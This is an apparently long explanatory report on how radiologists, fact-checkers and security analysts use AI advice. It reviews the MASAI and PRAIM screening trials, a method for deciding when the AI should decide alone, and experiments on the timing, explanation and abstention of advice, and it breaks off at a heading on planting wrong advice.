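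Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. There were 12% fewer with AI, or roughly 82 women compared with 93. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the number by more than 20%.

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, counted 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the patient, and *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis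 nor deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is the strongest evidence in this field that a hospital can give AI a large role without losing accuracy. But it tested the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall together, so we can't tell which of them produced the gain. It also doesn't show how often radiologists rejected correct advice. All the readings were done at one unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial supports using AI to sort scans but not selective automation.

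### A safety net after the first reading

In the German study, known as PRAIM, the AI viewer showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged a scan normal, and only if the AI rated it highly suspicious. The AI gave that rating to 3,959 scans in the AI group, and radiologists saw alerts on 2,233 of them. They accepted 1,077 of these alerts, or 48%. The accepted alerts were followed by 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all those in the group, and 142 of these cancers were invasive.

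Radiologists seem to have taken the alerts seriously, because they spent a median of 99 seconds reading scans in the safety net, compared with 30 seconds for scans without a tag. Some of the extra time may reflect harder images.

In PRAIM, the AI also advised radiologists, who saw its "normal" tag before they began reading. They spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may work partly by exploiting automation bias, which here could spare healthy women a recall. One AI model produced the tags and another produced the alerts. The developers tuned the first to miss as few cancers as possible and the second to raise few false alarms. A team that wants both all-clears and warnings from an AI should likewise set a separate threshold for each.

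### Working out who should decide

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) offers a method for choosing between these designs for yes-or-no decisions without testing every one. Agarwal and Moehring also led the experiment with 227 radiologists. The method requires a calibrated AI, whose stated probability of a yes, x, matches how often the answer is yes.

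1. Show people x for many cases whose true answers are known, and record how often they decide correctly at each value of x. This share is V(x).
2. Calculate how often the AI would be right alone. It answers yes if x is above 0.5 and no if x is below 0.5, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x.
3. Let the AI decide wherever V(x) is lower than that, and let people decide the rest.
4. Multiply each accuracy by the number of cases at that value of x, and add up the results to predict how well the whole arrangement will do.

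Suppose a security team has 1,000 alerts, and the software gives each a probability of being an attack:

| AI's probability, x | Alerts | AI alone is right | Analyst who sees x is right, V(x) | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 95% | 88% | AI closes the alert |
| 30% | 200 | 70% | 74% | Analyst |
| 50% | 100 | 50% | 66% | Analyst |
| 80% | 100 | 80% | 77% | AI escalates the alert |
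| 95% | 100 | 95% | 90% | AI escalates the alert |

The AI alone would get 840 alerts right. Analysts who saw its probabilities and decided every alert would get 821 right. With the split in the last column, 864 would be right, and analysts would handle only 300 alerts.

Analysts could always copy the AI's answer, so if V(x) is below the AI's accuracy, they are misusing the information they have. The AI should decide those cases, even if the team doesn't know whether the cause is distrust, overconfidence or boredom.

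How much to tell people about the cases they keep also depends on the shape of V(x). Suppose half of the unclear alerts have a 40% chance of being attacks and half have a 60% chance, and analysts who see the exact figure are right about 70% of the time on both. If the software showed only an even chance for every alert, they would be right 66% of the time. The exact figure is better here, as it is whenever V(x) is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. But if people stop thinking when they see a confident prediction, V(x) may drop towards its ends, and they may then make better decisions with a vaguer message.

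Accuracy is the wrong target when one kind of error is much worse than the other. Of the 500 alerts at 5%, 25 are attacks. If the AI closes all 500, it is 95% accurate but misses every attack. Suppose the analysts would catch 15 of the attacks but also raise 50 false alarms. Their accuracy would be only 88%, but they would be the better choice if missing an attack is more than 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm (50 ÷ 15). Similarly, a breast screening system that cleared every woman would be right more than 99% of the time while missing every cancer. Agarwal and colleagues allow for this, since V(x) can measure any outcome the team cares about. A hospital should use a measure that counts a missed cancer as worse than a needless recall.

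### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 1,501 members of the American public in July 2024. Each person judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, then a leading model, which ran without internet access. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers.

On average they were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly what the AI would have scored alone (73.3%). But they did much better than the AI when it was unsure, getting 62% right when it put the chance at 50%. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it. The economists used these results to predict how well other arrangements would work, and in September they tried five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants:

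| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with advice | 75.1% | 74.9% |

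Selective automation did better than either people with AI advice or the AI alone. Once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its opinion on the rest added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An AI's opinion is not very informative when the AI is unsure. Selective automation also cut the average human time per statement, counting those the AI handled, from about 45 seconds to 20 when people saw the AI's opinion on the remaining cases and 16 when they didn't.

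A formula that combined people's own probability estimates with the AI's would have reached 75.3%, barely more than the best arrangement in the table. At least for this task, it would not have been worth building a more complex system that asked for the person's opinion first.

Participants under-responded to the AI mainly because they overestimated how accurate their own information was. Statements they called certainly false were true 29% of the time, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting the neglect of the AI. Teaching participants how good the AI was would therefore have helped little. Showing them how often they were wrong when they felt certain might have helped more, but nobody tested that.

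People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement the AI rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. The reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of their own information.

### What changes when the AI improves

Because V(x) describes people and not a particular AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate how a newer model would change the results without recruiting new participants. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web access. It classified 86.4% of statements correctly on its own. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than full automation. If people decided every statement with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

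On these estimates, requiring a person to approve every answer went from making almost no difference to making the results clearly worse. The estimates assume that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. Sol may also be considerably more accurate than 86.4%, because the answer key was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of the 20 supposed errors that the economists checked.

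### From fact-checkers to specialists

Professionals may misuse advice for different reasons than amateurs do. Agarwal and colleagues applied the radiology experiment's formula to the fact-checkers and found a weight of 0.8 on the AI's evidence and 1.6 on the fact-checkers' own. The radiologists' weights were 0.26 and 0.87. They suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. This is plausible, but the contrast depends on the radiologists' weights before recalibration, which made them nearly equal.

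Uncertain advice didn't help the fact-checkers, but it made the radiologists perform worse. So a radiology department might do best to let the AI handle the cases where it is confident and hide its advice on the rest, at least until the radiologist has recorded her own assessment.

Radiologists and their AI also have more evidence in common than the fact-checkers and GPT-4o did. Only the fact-checkers could search the web, so their judgements correlated weakly with GPT-4o's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

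A radiologist and an AI look at the same image, so their judgements probably overlap much more. If so, V(x) still describes what happens when the probability is displayed, as it was when the hospital measured V(x), but it no longer reliably predicts what would happen if the hospital hid the probability or made it vaguer.

Measuring V(x) is also harder when the condition is rare. Across both groups in PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 scans that the AI tagged as normal, about one in 5,800. At that rate, a hospital would need more than half a million scans tagged as normal to collect 100 such cancers and measure how well its radiologists catch them.

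### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued in a 2025 editorial that radiologists and AI should stop working on the same judgement. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) quotes Rajpurkar as saying that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". The two propose three arrangements:

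- The AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between having the AI review cases first and having the doctor do so. In one example, a trauma centre lets the AI review chest X-rays first overnight but has the doctor go first when teaching trainees.

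The radiology and fact-checking experiments support Rajpurkar and Topol's diagnosis of the problem, but only their third arrangement removes the need to judge the AI's work, and only for the cases the AI handles alone. A radiologist who reads an AI's summary of the records still relies on it, and may notice an omission less easily than a wrong diagnosis. MASAI is a counterexample, since its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks and still found more cancers. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes before wide use. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, so he also has a commercial interest.

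### Objections to letting the AI decide alone

An AI's risk estimates can be calibrated on average but badly wrong for a rare group. Suppose it clears the scans of 10,000 women, estimating each woman's cancer risk at 0.1%, and 10 of them have cancer, so the estimates are exactly right on average. If 100 of the women have an unusual condition and five of the cancers are among them, the risk in that group is 5%, fifty times the AI's estimate. A hospital can send such groups to radiologists regardless of the AI's score, if it knows which groups they are.

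An AI's calibration can also fail at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from Britain's National Health Service. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised cancer detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming data differed enough that they had to reset its threshold. A radiologist might notice that an AI had begun flagging too many scans, but nobody would be looking at the scans it wrongly cleared. This problem is harder for security teams because attackers can change their emails until the software clears them.

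Automating some cases changes the mix left for people. If the AI had removed every scan it tagged as normal in PRAIM, the rate of detected cancer among the scans radiologists read would have risen from about 6 to 14 per 1,000. Radiologists suspect cancer more readily when they see it more often, so they might recall more women than Eisemann and colleagues' simulation assumed.

People may also lose skills they no longer practise. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The risk is greatest for trainees, who might never see enough normal scans to learn to recognise them.

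When no radiologist reads a scan, accountability also shifts to the person who chose the AI's threshold, because that choice in effect determines how many cancers the AI may miss. A hospital should name that person and record the reasons for the choice before automation begins, whatever the courts decide about liability.

### Autonomous reading by late 2026

In September 2026, Vara, the Berlin company whose software PRAIM used, announced European certification for an AI that can clear screening mammograms on its own when they are clearly normal (Vara, 2026). The software is in class IIb, the EU's second-highest risk class for medical devices. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, describes the certification as the first of its kind. All other scans still go to at least one radiologist, according to Pixel Magazine's *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação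 CE para dispensar radiologista* (2026).

European device regulation therefore does not require a human to read every screening mammogram. But a certificate allows a company to sell a product without obliging screening programmes to change their procedures. European guidelines recommended double reading when Lång and colleagues reported on MASAI, and the German programme was bound by a national guideline during PRAIM. A clinic would need to check its own programme's rules before removing a reader. Vara employees also co-wrote the PRAIM study, and the study only simulated what would happen if nobody read the normal scans.

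In the United States, an AI that screens for diabetic eye disease without a specialist met the endpoints set for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a trial of 900 people. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that it found 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients. More recently, the FDA gave its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up its review of a device but does not authorise its sale, to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). A similar product received the designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). A radiologist who uses either product will still have to decide how far to rely on its drafts.

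## Presenting advice so that it can be used and checked

If a person still makes the decision, the hospital or security team has to choose how to present the AI's advice to her. She may leave good advice unused because it takes too long to check, and a convincing explanation may lead her to accept bad advice.

### Before or after the first opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors do better if they see an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. The researchers reused the written cases from Goh's first GPT-4 trial and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working alongside a doctor. Seventy American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six cases. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted each case into the system and read its diagnoses and suggested next steps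 before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered first, pasted in the case with their answers, and then kept or revised them. Both groups could also read a comparison of the two opinions, with comments on each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI (first answers of the AI-second group) | 75% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion second | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
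| AI alone | 87% |

Each order closed more than half of the gap between unaided doctors and the AI alone, whereas access to GPT-4 closed only about an eighth of it in Goh's trial. Everett and colleagues credit the structured workflow. Pasting in the whole case prevented poorly written prompts, but the doctors were also more used to AI. Only 8% were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

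The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. They were also about a minute and a half faster per case, once the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

Showing the advice first risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who has just read the AI's diagnosis may look for findings that fit it and give less thought to alternatives. The trial can't show how much harm this did, because the AI was usually right and a doctor who copied it would have scored well.

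Suppose a doctor's own opinion would differ from the AI's in 100 cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them and the doctor in the other 20. Seeing the advice first raises her acceptance of correct advice from 60% to 70% and of wrong advice from 30% to 50%. She gains eight right answers and loses four, so her score improves even though she over-relies more often. If the AI were right in only 60 of the 100 cases, the same changes in acceptance would gain her six and lose her eight, so her score would fall.

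Advice could also do harm when doctors read it after giving their own answers. Once they had read it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

An AI can also anchor on the doctor's opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when it had received them first, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who pastes in her own answer may therefore get it back and mistake this for independent support. The remedy is to have the AI assess the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and to show her the result afterwards. The German mammography software avoids this problem because it rates the images without receiving the radiologist's opinion.

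*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on how timing changes the effect of wrong advice. The study varied when the advice appeared and what explanation came with it. The 153 primary care doctors who took part ended up about equally accurate with either timing. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department.

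However, Xu and colleagues classed doctors as "deferential" if they were wrong in every case that the AI got wrong, and found more of them when the AI went first. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share was 19 percentage points higher with the AI first. The study had only about 19 doctors for each combination of order and explanation, so this is a difference of three or four people. The label also doesn't reliably identify deference. Without AI, these doctors gave the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, so a doctor who ignored the AI completely would still have been classed as deferential roughly three times in four.

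Neither experiment settles which order produces better decisions. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the skin study's researchers favour asking for a diagnosis first, then using the AI to suggest conditions the person may have missed. Recording a first opinion also lets a hospital measure reliance, and it made mock jurors more lenient. But if each opinion took 30 seconds, a security team with 4,484 alerts a day would spend about 37 hours a day on them. Such a team could ask for a first opinion only on alerts where a mistake would be especially harmful.

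### Explanations that persuade

All of Xu and colleagues' participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

The doctors did best with the prediction alone. With it, the share of cases in which they ranked the right condition first rose by about 26 percentage points, compared with about 18 for the written explanation. This difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't prove that explanations make doctors' diagnoses worse, but it gives a hospital no reason to pay extra for explanations.

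With or without explanations, the doctors left much of the correct advice unused. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the doctors put the right condition first in only 33% and included it among their three diagnoses in 60%. They seem to have often accepted the AI's answer as a possibility without preferring it to their own.

Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, but that isn't enough to support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the doctors were resilient to it. They had few right answers to lose, and a doctor who swapped her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. A comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more, is better evidence that experience protects people.

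Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public on an easier task, telling melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) from a harmless mole. Without help, they were right 69.7% of the time. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images each person saw.

| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
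| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If all errors count equally, the explanation improves overall accuracy when the AI is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). In this experiment, explanations raised accuracy by making people follow a good AI more often, without helping them tell good advice from bad. A hospital that wanted people to catch the AI's errors would need something else, such as a nudge to pause before accepting its advice.

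When the AI was right, written explanations persuaded people more than heat maps or similar images did, even when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. When the AI was wrong, the text could be just as plausible. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. The language model mostly described ambiguous features as clear signs of disease, an error that someone without medical training could hardly detect. It seldom invented features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have made its tone more confident.

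Specialists may benefit more from explanations because they can judge whether the explanations are sound. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% accuracy when they saw AI predictions with explanations and 79.9% when they saw predictions alone. Thirty-four did better with the explanations and 20 did worse. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the AI and confidence in their own diagnoses.

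The style of explanation seemed to matter more in a small security experiment. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to classify simulated alerts with an AI's recommendations. Each person judged four alerts with each style:

| Explanation | Right decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0 to 100) |
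|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual (what would change the recommendation) | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with reasoning on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

A counterfactual explanation might be that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. The analyst then knows which fact to check. Written reasoning was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically, much as the public did in the skin study.

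The experiment has serious gaps, though. Nobody worked without an explanation, and Rajhans doesn't separate correct recommendations from wrong ones, so the more successful styles may have helped people judge the advice or only persuaded them to follow it. Rajhans also reports higher "trust calibration" for these styles, but measured it only with a trust questionnaire, which can't show whether the trust was deserved. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

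### Evidence that takes less time to check than to find

If checking an AI's answer takes as long as doing the task, a careful person gains nothing from the answer. Let m be the minutes the task takes by hand, v the minutes needed to check the AI's answer and a the share of answers that are right. If a check always exposes a wrong answer, and the person then does the task herself, her average time with the AI is

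v + (1 − a)m,

which is shorter than m only if v < am.

If a task takes an analyst 15 minutes and the AI is right 80% of the time, a three-minute check brings the average down to six minutes, because she redoes the task only when the AI is wrong. If she has to repeat every search to check the answer, the average rises to 18 minutes, and it is reasonable for her to ignore the AI even though it is usually right. Accepting every answer unchecked would save her even more time, so a tool that is hard to check can lead careful staff to under-rely on it and hurried staff to over-rely on it.

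*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a large university's security operations centre, where two doctoral students worked as first-tier analysts. The students noticed that analysts spent much of a shift copying addresses or device names from one system into the next, and comparatively little time judging whether an alert was a real attack.

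The researchers built an AI system, the Companion, to do the copying. It reads an alert, searches the centre's logs, looks up suspicious addresses, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report in the format that analysts already use. It can't change anything in the centre's systems. For the last four months, experienced analysts could choose to use it on real alerts, and remained responsible for the decision.

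Analysts used the Companion on only three of the study's tickets during the first four weeks. It presented its search results as text, and although the text was correct, analysts were unwilling to accept it. One insisted on repeating every search. The researchers then had the software visit each page it had consulted and attach a screenshot, as analysts already did in their own reports. Analysts knew the screenshots weren't made up, because the language model could write text but not create images.

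Use of the system rose from about 1% of the centre's tickets in the first four weeks to 48% in the last four. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the tickets that had them. The screenshots probably helped, but there was no comparison group. The analysts were also getting used to the system, and part of the increase came after the researchers improved the layout of the reports in July.

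Banstola and colleagues compared the Companion's drafts with the analysts' final reports on 108 tickets:

| What the analyst kept | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 98 (91%) |
| The recommended action, including "no action" | 74 (69%) |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 (67%) |

The 91% therefore overstates how much analysts relied on the Companion's judgement. They used its evidence readily but often reached their own conclusions. Of the 40 alerts it rated uncertain, they closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of these involved the same kind of connection, which would look odd in many workplaces but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. This is another broken-leg case, because the analysts had relevant knowledge that the Companion lacked.

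The analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets and never added a stronger one. They closed seven alerts as benign that the Companion had labelled malicious. Banstola and colleagues judged one of the seven to be a clear error by the Companion and the other six to be matters of judgement. No independent expert reinvestigated the tickets, so it is unclear whether the analysts wrongly rejected some warnings or how many errors they accepted. One analyst discovered that the Companion had invented a suspicious web address only by asking where the address came from. Screenshots show what a search returned, but an analyst still has to notice when a claim has no screenshot.

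Three analysts handled 100 of the 108 tickets, and Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time. The estimate is rough:

| Analyst | Own estimate without the Companion | Median time with it |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | About 15 minutes for a usual ticket | 7.6 minutes |
| A5 | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20 to 30 for a complex one | 20.6 minutes |

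The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. But the manual times come from memory, and analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion. A5 reported saving ten minutes a ticket, which is impossible on a ticket that takes eight minutes by hand. The results come from a single university, and the researchers were evaluating a system they had built. By the end, A2 told them, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." This shows the Companion had become useful, but a manager should want to know whether A2 still checked its work as carefully.

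Earlier fieldwork in an American hospital suggests that ease of checking also depends on the material a professional has available. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, spent more than 500 hours observing radiologists and studied 40 of them in three departments. One department used AI to look for lung cancer, another to look for breast cancer, and the third to estimate children's bone age. In all three, radiologists formed an opinion before opening the AI's result, the result often differed from their opinion, and the AI gave no reasons.

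Only the lung radiologists regularly used the AI's results to revise their diagnoses. A CT scan consists of many thin slices, so when the AI marked an unexpected spot, they could scroll through the neighbouring slices to see whether it was a nodule or part of a blood vessel. They could also change the contrast and compare earlier scans. One radiologist examined three spots that the AI had marked and he hadn't, rejected one and added the other two to his report. These checks took extra time, but the radiologists thought they were worth it.

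In the other two departments, radiologists mostly ignored the AI or accepted its result without much thought. Mammograms and ordinary X-rays gave them fewer ways to investigate a disagreement. Lebovitz and colleagues couldn't separate this from other differences between the departments, and they didn't measure whether the final diagnoses were right. The later German and Swedish screening results also show that radiologists can benefit from AI marks on mammograms. Still, a hospital whose staff ignore an AI should ask how they can investigate when its result differs from theirs. If they can only look at the same image again, a link to the patient's earlier images might help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

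### Showing confidence or giving no advice

Calibrated probabilities help people give more weight to advice that is more likely to be right. Suppose software flags 100 alerts as attacks, and it is right on 95% of the first 50 and 60% of the other 50. An analyst working alone would be right on 75% of each group. If the software shows only the word "attack", she does best by accepting every flag, which gives 77.5 correct decisions on average. If it also shows the probabilities, she can accept the first group and use her own judgement on the second, for an average of 85.

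People don't always use the numbers this well. The radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities became less accurate when the AI was unsure. In Rajhans's experiment, people did worst with the confidence display alone, and 42% said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. Rajhans doesn't report whether the displayed confidence was calibrated, so looking more closely may not have helped them much.

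The software could instead give no advice on the 50 doubtful alerts, which researchers call abstention. The analyst would again make 85 correct decisions on average, without having to interpret a probability. But this works only if she keeps listening to the advice she does get.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this with 455 people recruited online. Each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's advice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group saw "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

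| | Advice on every decision | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 115 people who rated their financial skill highest | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstention clearly affected self-rated experts differently from everyone else, although the fall among the others, taken alone, could be due to chance. Actual accuracy didn't predict who responded well, so the effect depended on how skilled people believed they were.

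Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their first answer was poor, experts given constant advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while acceptance among experts whose AI sometimes abstained went from 61% to 67%. The experts whose AI sometimes abstained also found the work less mentally demanding, which fits the idea that weighing up constant advice wears people out. But the researchers estimate that the lower mental demand explains only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which abstention raised acceptance.

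Another explanation is that constant advice was more annoying. Every decision had two good answers, and on two of the middle four decisions the constant adviser recommended the other good answer to people who had already chosen one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that people became less receptive when the adviser disagreed with them more often, but they tested this on few experts.

All the advice in the experiment was sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention also makes people accept more wrong advice. The researchers told participants that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they chose at random when it would abstain. A hospital that tells its doctors the same thing has to make sure it is true, because if the AI abstains at random or is badly calibrated, doctors may trust its remaining advice more than they should.

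In alert triage, abstention creates a further risk because an analyst who sees no warning may assume that the AI found no threat, even though it had not reached a conclusion. The screen should distinguish "no advice" from "no threat found".

### Letting people adjust the AI

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. In the first of three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 people forecast how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They all learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

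In one experiment, some participants had to choose between using a model's forecasts for 20 students unchanged and using only their own. If they chose the model, a second group could adjust every forecast by up to ten points, and a third could overrule it on ten of the students. A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked. People chose the model considerably more often if they could modify it, and their forecasts were more accurate as a result.

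In the second study, the size of the permitted adjustment had little effect on how many people chose the model. In the third, people who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again.

Letting people make small adjustments is therefore a simple way to increase reliance. Keeping the adjustments small also limits the damage, since they often make forecasts worse. Even if someone moved every forecast the full ten points in the wrong direction, the average error would rise only from 17.5 to 27.5 points. With unlimited adjustments, it could rise much more. Dietvorst and colleagues found that limiting adjustments led to better performance in the long run.

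These studies tested numerical forecasts, which can be adjusted by ten points, unlike a diagnosis of cancer. Hospitals and security teams would have to offer control over something else, such as a report's layout or the order in which the AI gathers evidence. The university's analysts had this kind of control over the Companion because they could rewrite the instructions that set its investigation routine and report format.

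Banstola and colleagues scored how closely each final report matched the Companion's draft. The median match was 98% on the 55 tickets that used an analyst's own instructions, compared with 70% on the 38 that used the original ones. It was 94% on 15 tickets that used the researchers' revised instructions, which changed only the report's layout. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from giving drafts the layout analysts wanted, regardless of who wrote the instructions.

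Letting analysts control the investigation itself is riskier. An analyst could tell the AI to stop searching once network traffic looks like a routine software update, and so miss an attacker who imitates one. The team should test new instructions on old tickets that include known attacks before anyone uses them on live alerts.

### Comparing the choices

Few of these studies measured correct and wrong advice separately, so some effects in the table are inferences and others are unknown.

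| Choice | Effect on correct advice | Effect on wrong advice | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show advice before the person's first opinion | People probably use more of it | People probably accept more of it | Moderate: two randomised experiments, with no clear difference in overall accuracy |
| Add a written explanation | The public uses more; no clear gain for primary care doctors | The public accepts more; unclear for doctors | Good for the public, weak for professionals |
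| Show what would change the recommendation | Unknown; overall accuracy was higher than with a confidence display | Unknown | Weak: 24 people and simulated alerts |
| Attach evidence that people can check quickly | People probably use more of it | Should be easier to catch, but nobody counted the errors that got through | Weak to moderate: fieldwork at one university and one hospital |
| Show a calibrated probability | Helps people see which advice to follow | Can expose doubtful advice, but people often misuse uncertain predictions | Strong in theory, mixed in experiments |
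| Give no advice on some cases | Self-rated experts accept more; others may accept less | Untested | Moderate for online volunteers, none for professionals |
| Let people adjust the AI's output | People choose the algorithm more often | People can correct errors or add new ones | Good for numerical forecasts, weak for medicine and security |

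## Checking for over-reliance after deployment

Measures that lead doctors to use more of an AI's correct advice can also lead them to accept more of its mistakes, even when their overall results improve. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors made more accurate diagnoses with an AI assistant called CORA. Doctors who were wrong at first switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time when it was right, but those who were right at first gave up their own answer about a third of the time when CORA was wrong. Doctors who thought that CORA's citations supported its answer accepted more of its correct advice and resisted less of its wrong advice.

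A survey of trust is unlikely to reveal over-reliance. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The same paper describes a study of 223 dermatologists who made little use of AI advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites experiments in which ignoring a second opinion from an AI was the more common and more harmful mistake. A department therefore has to test its own staff for both over-reliance and under-reliance.

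### Planting wrong advice

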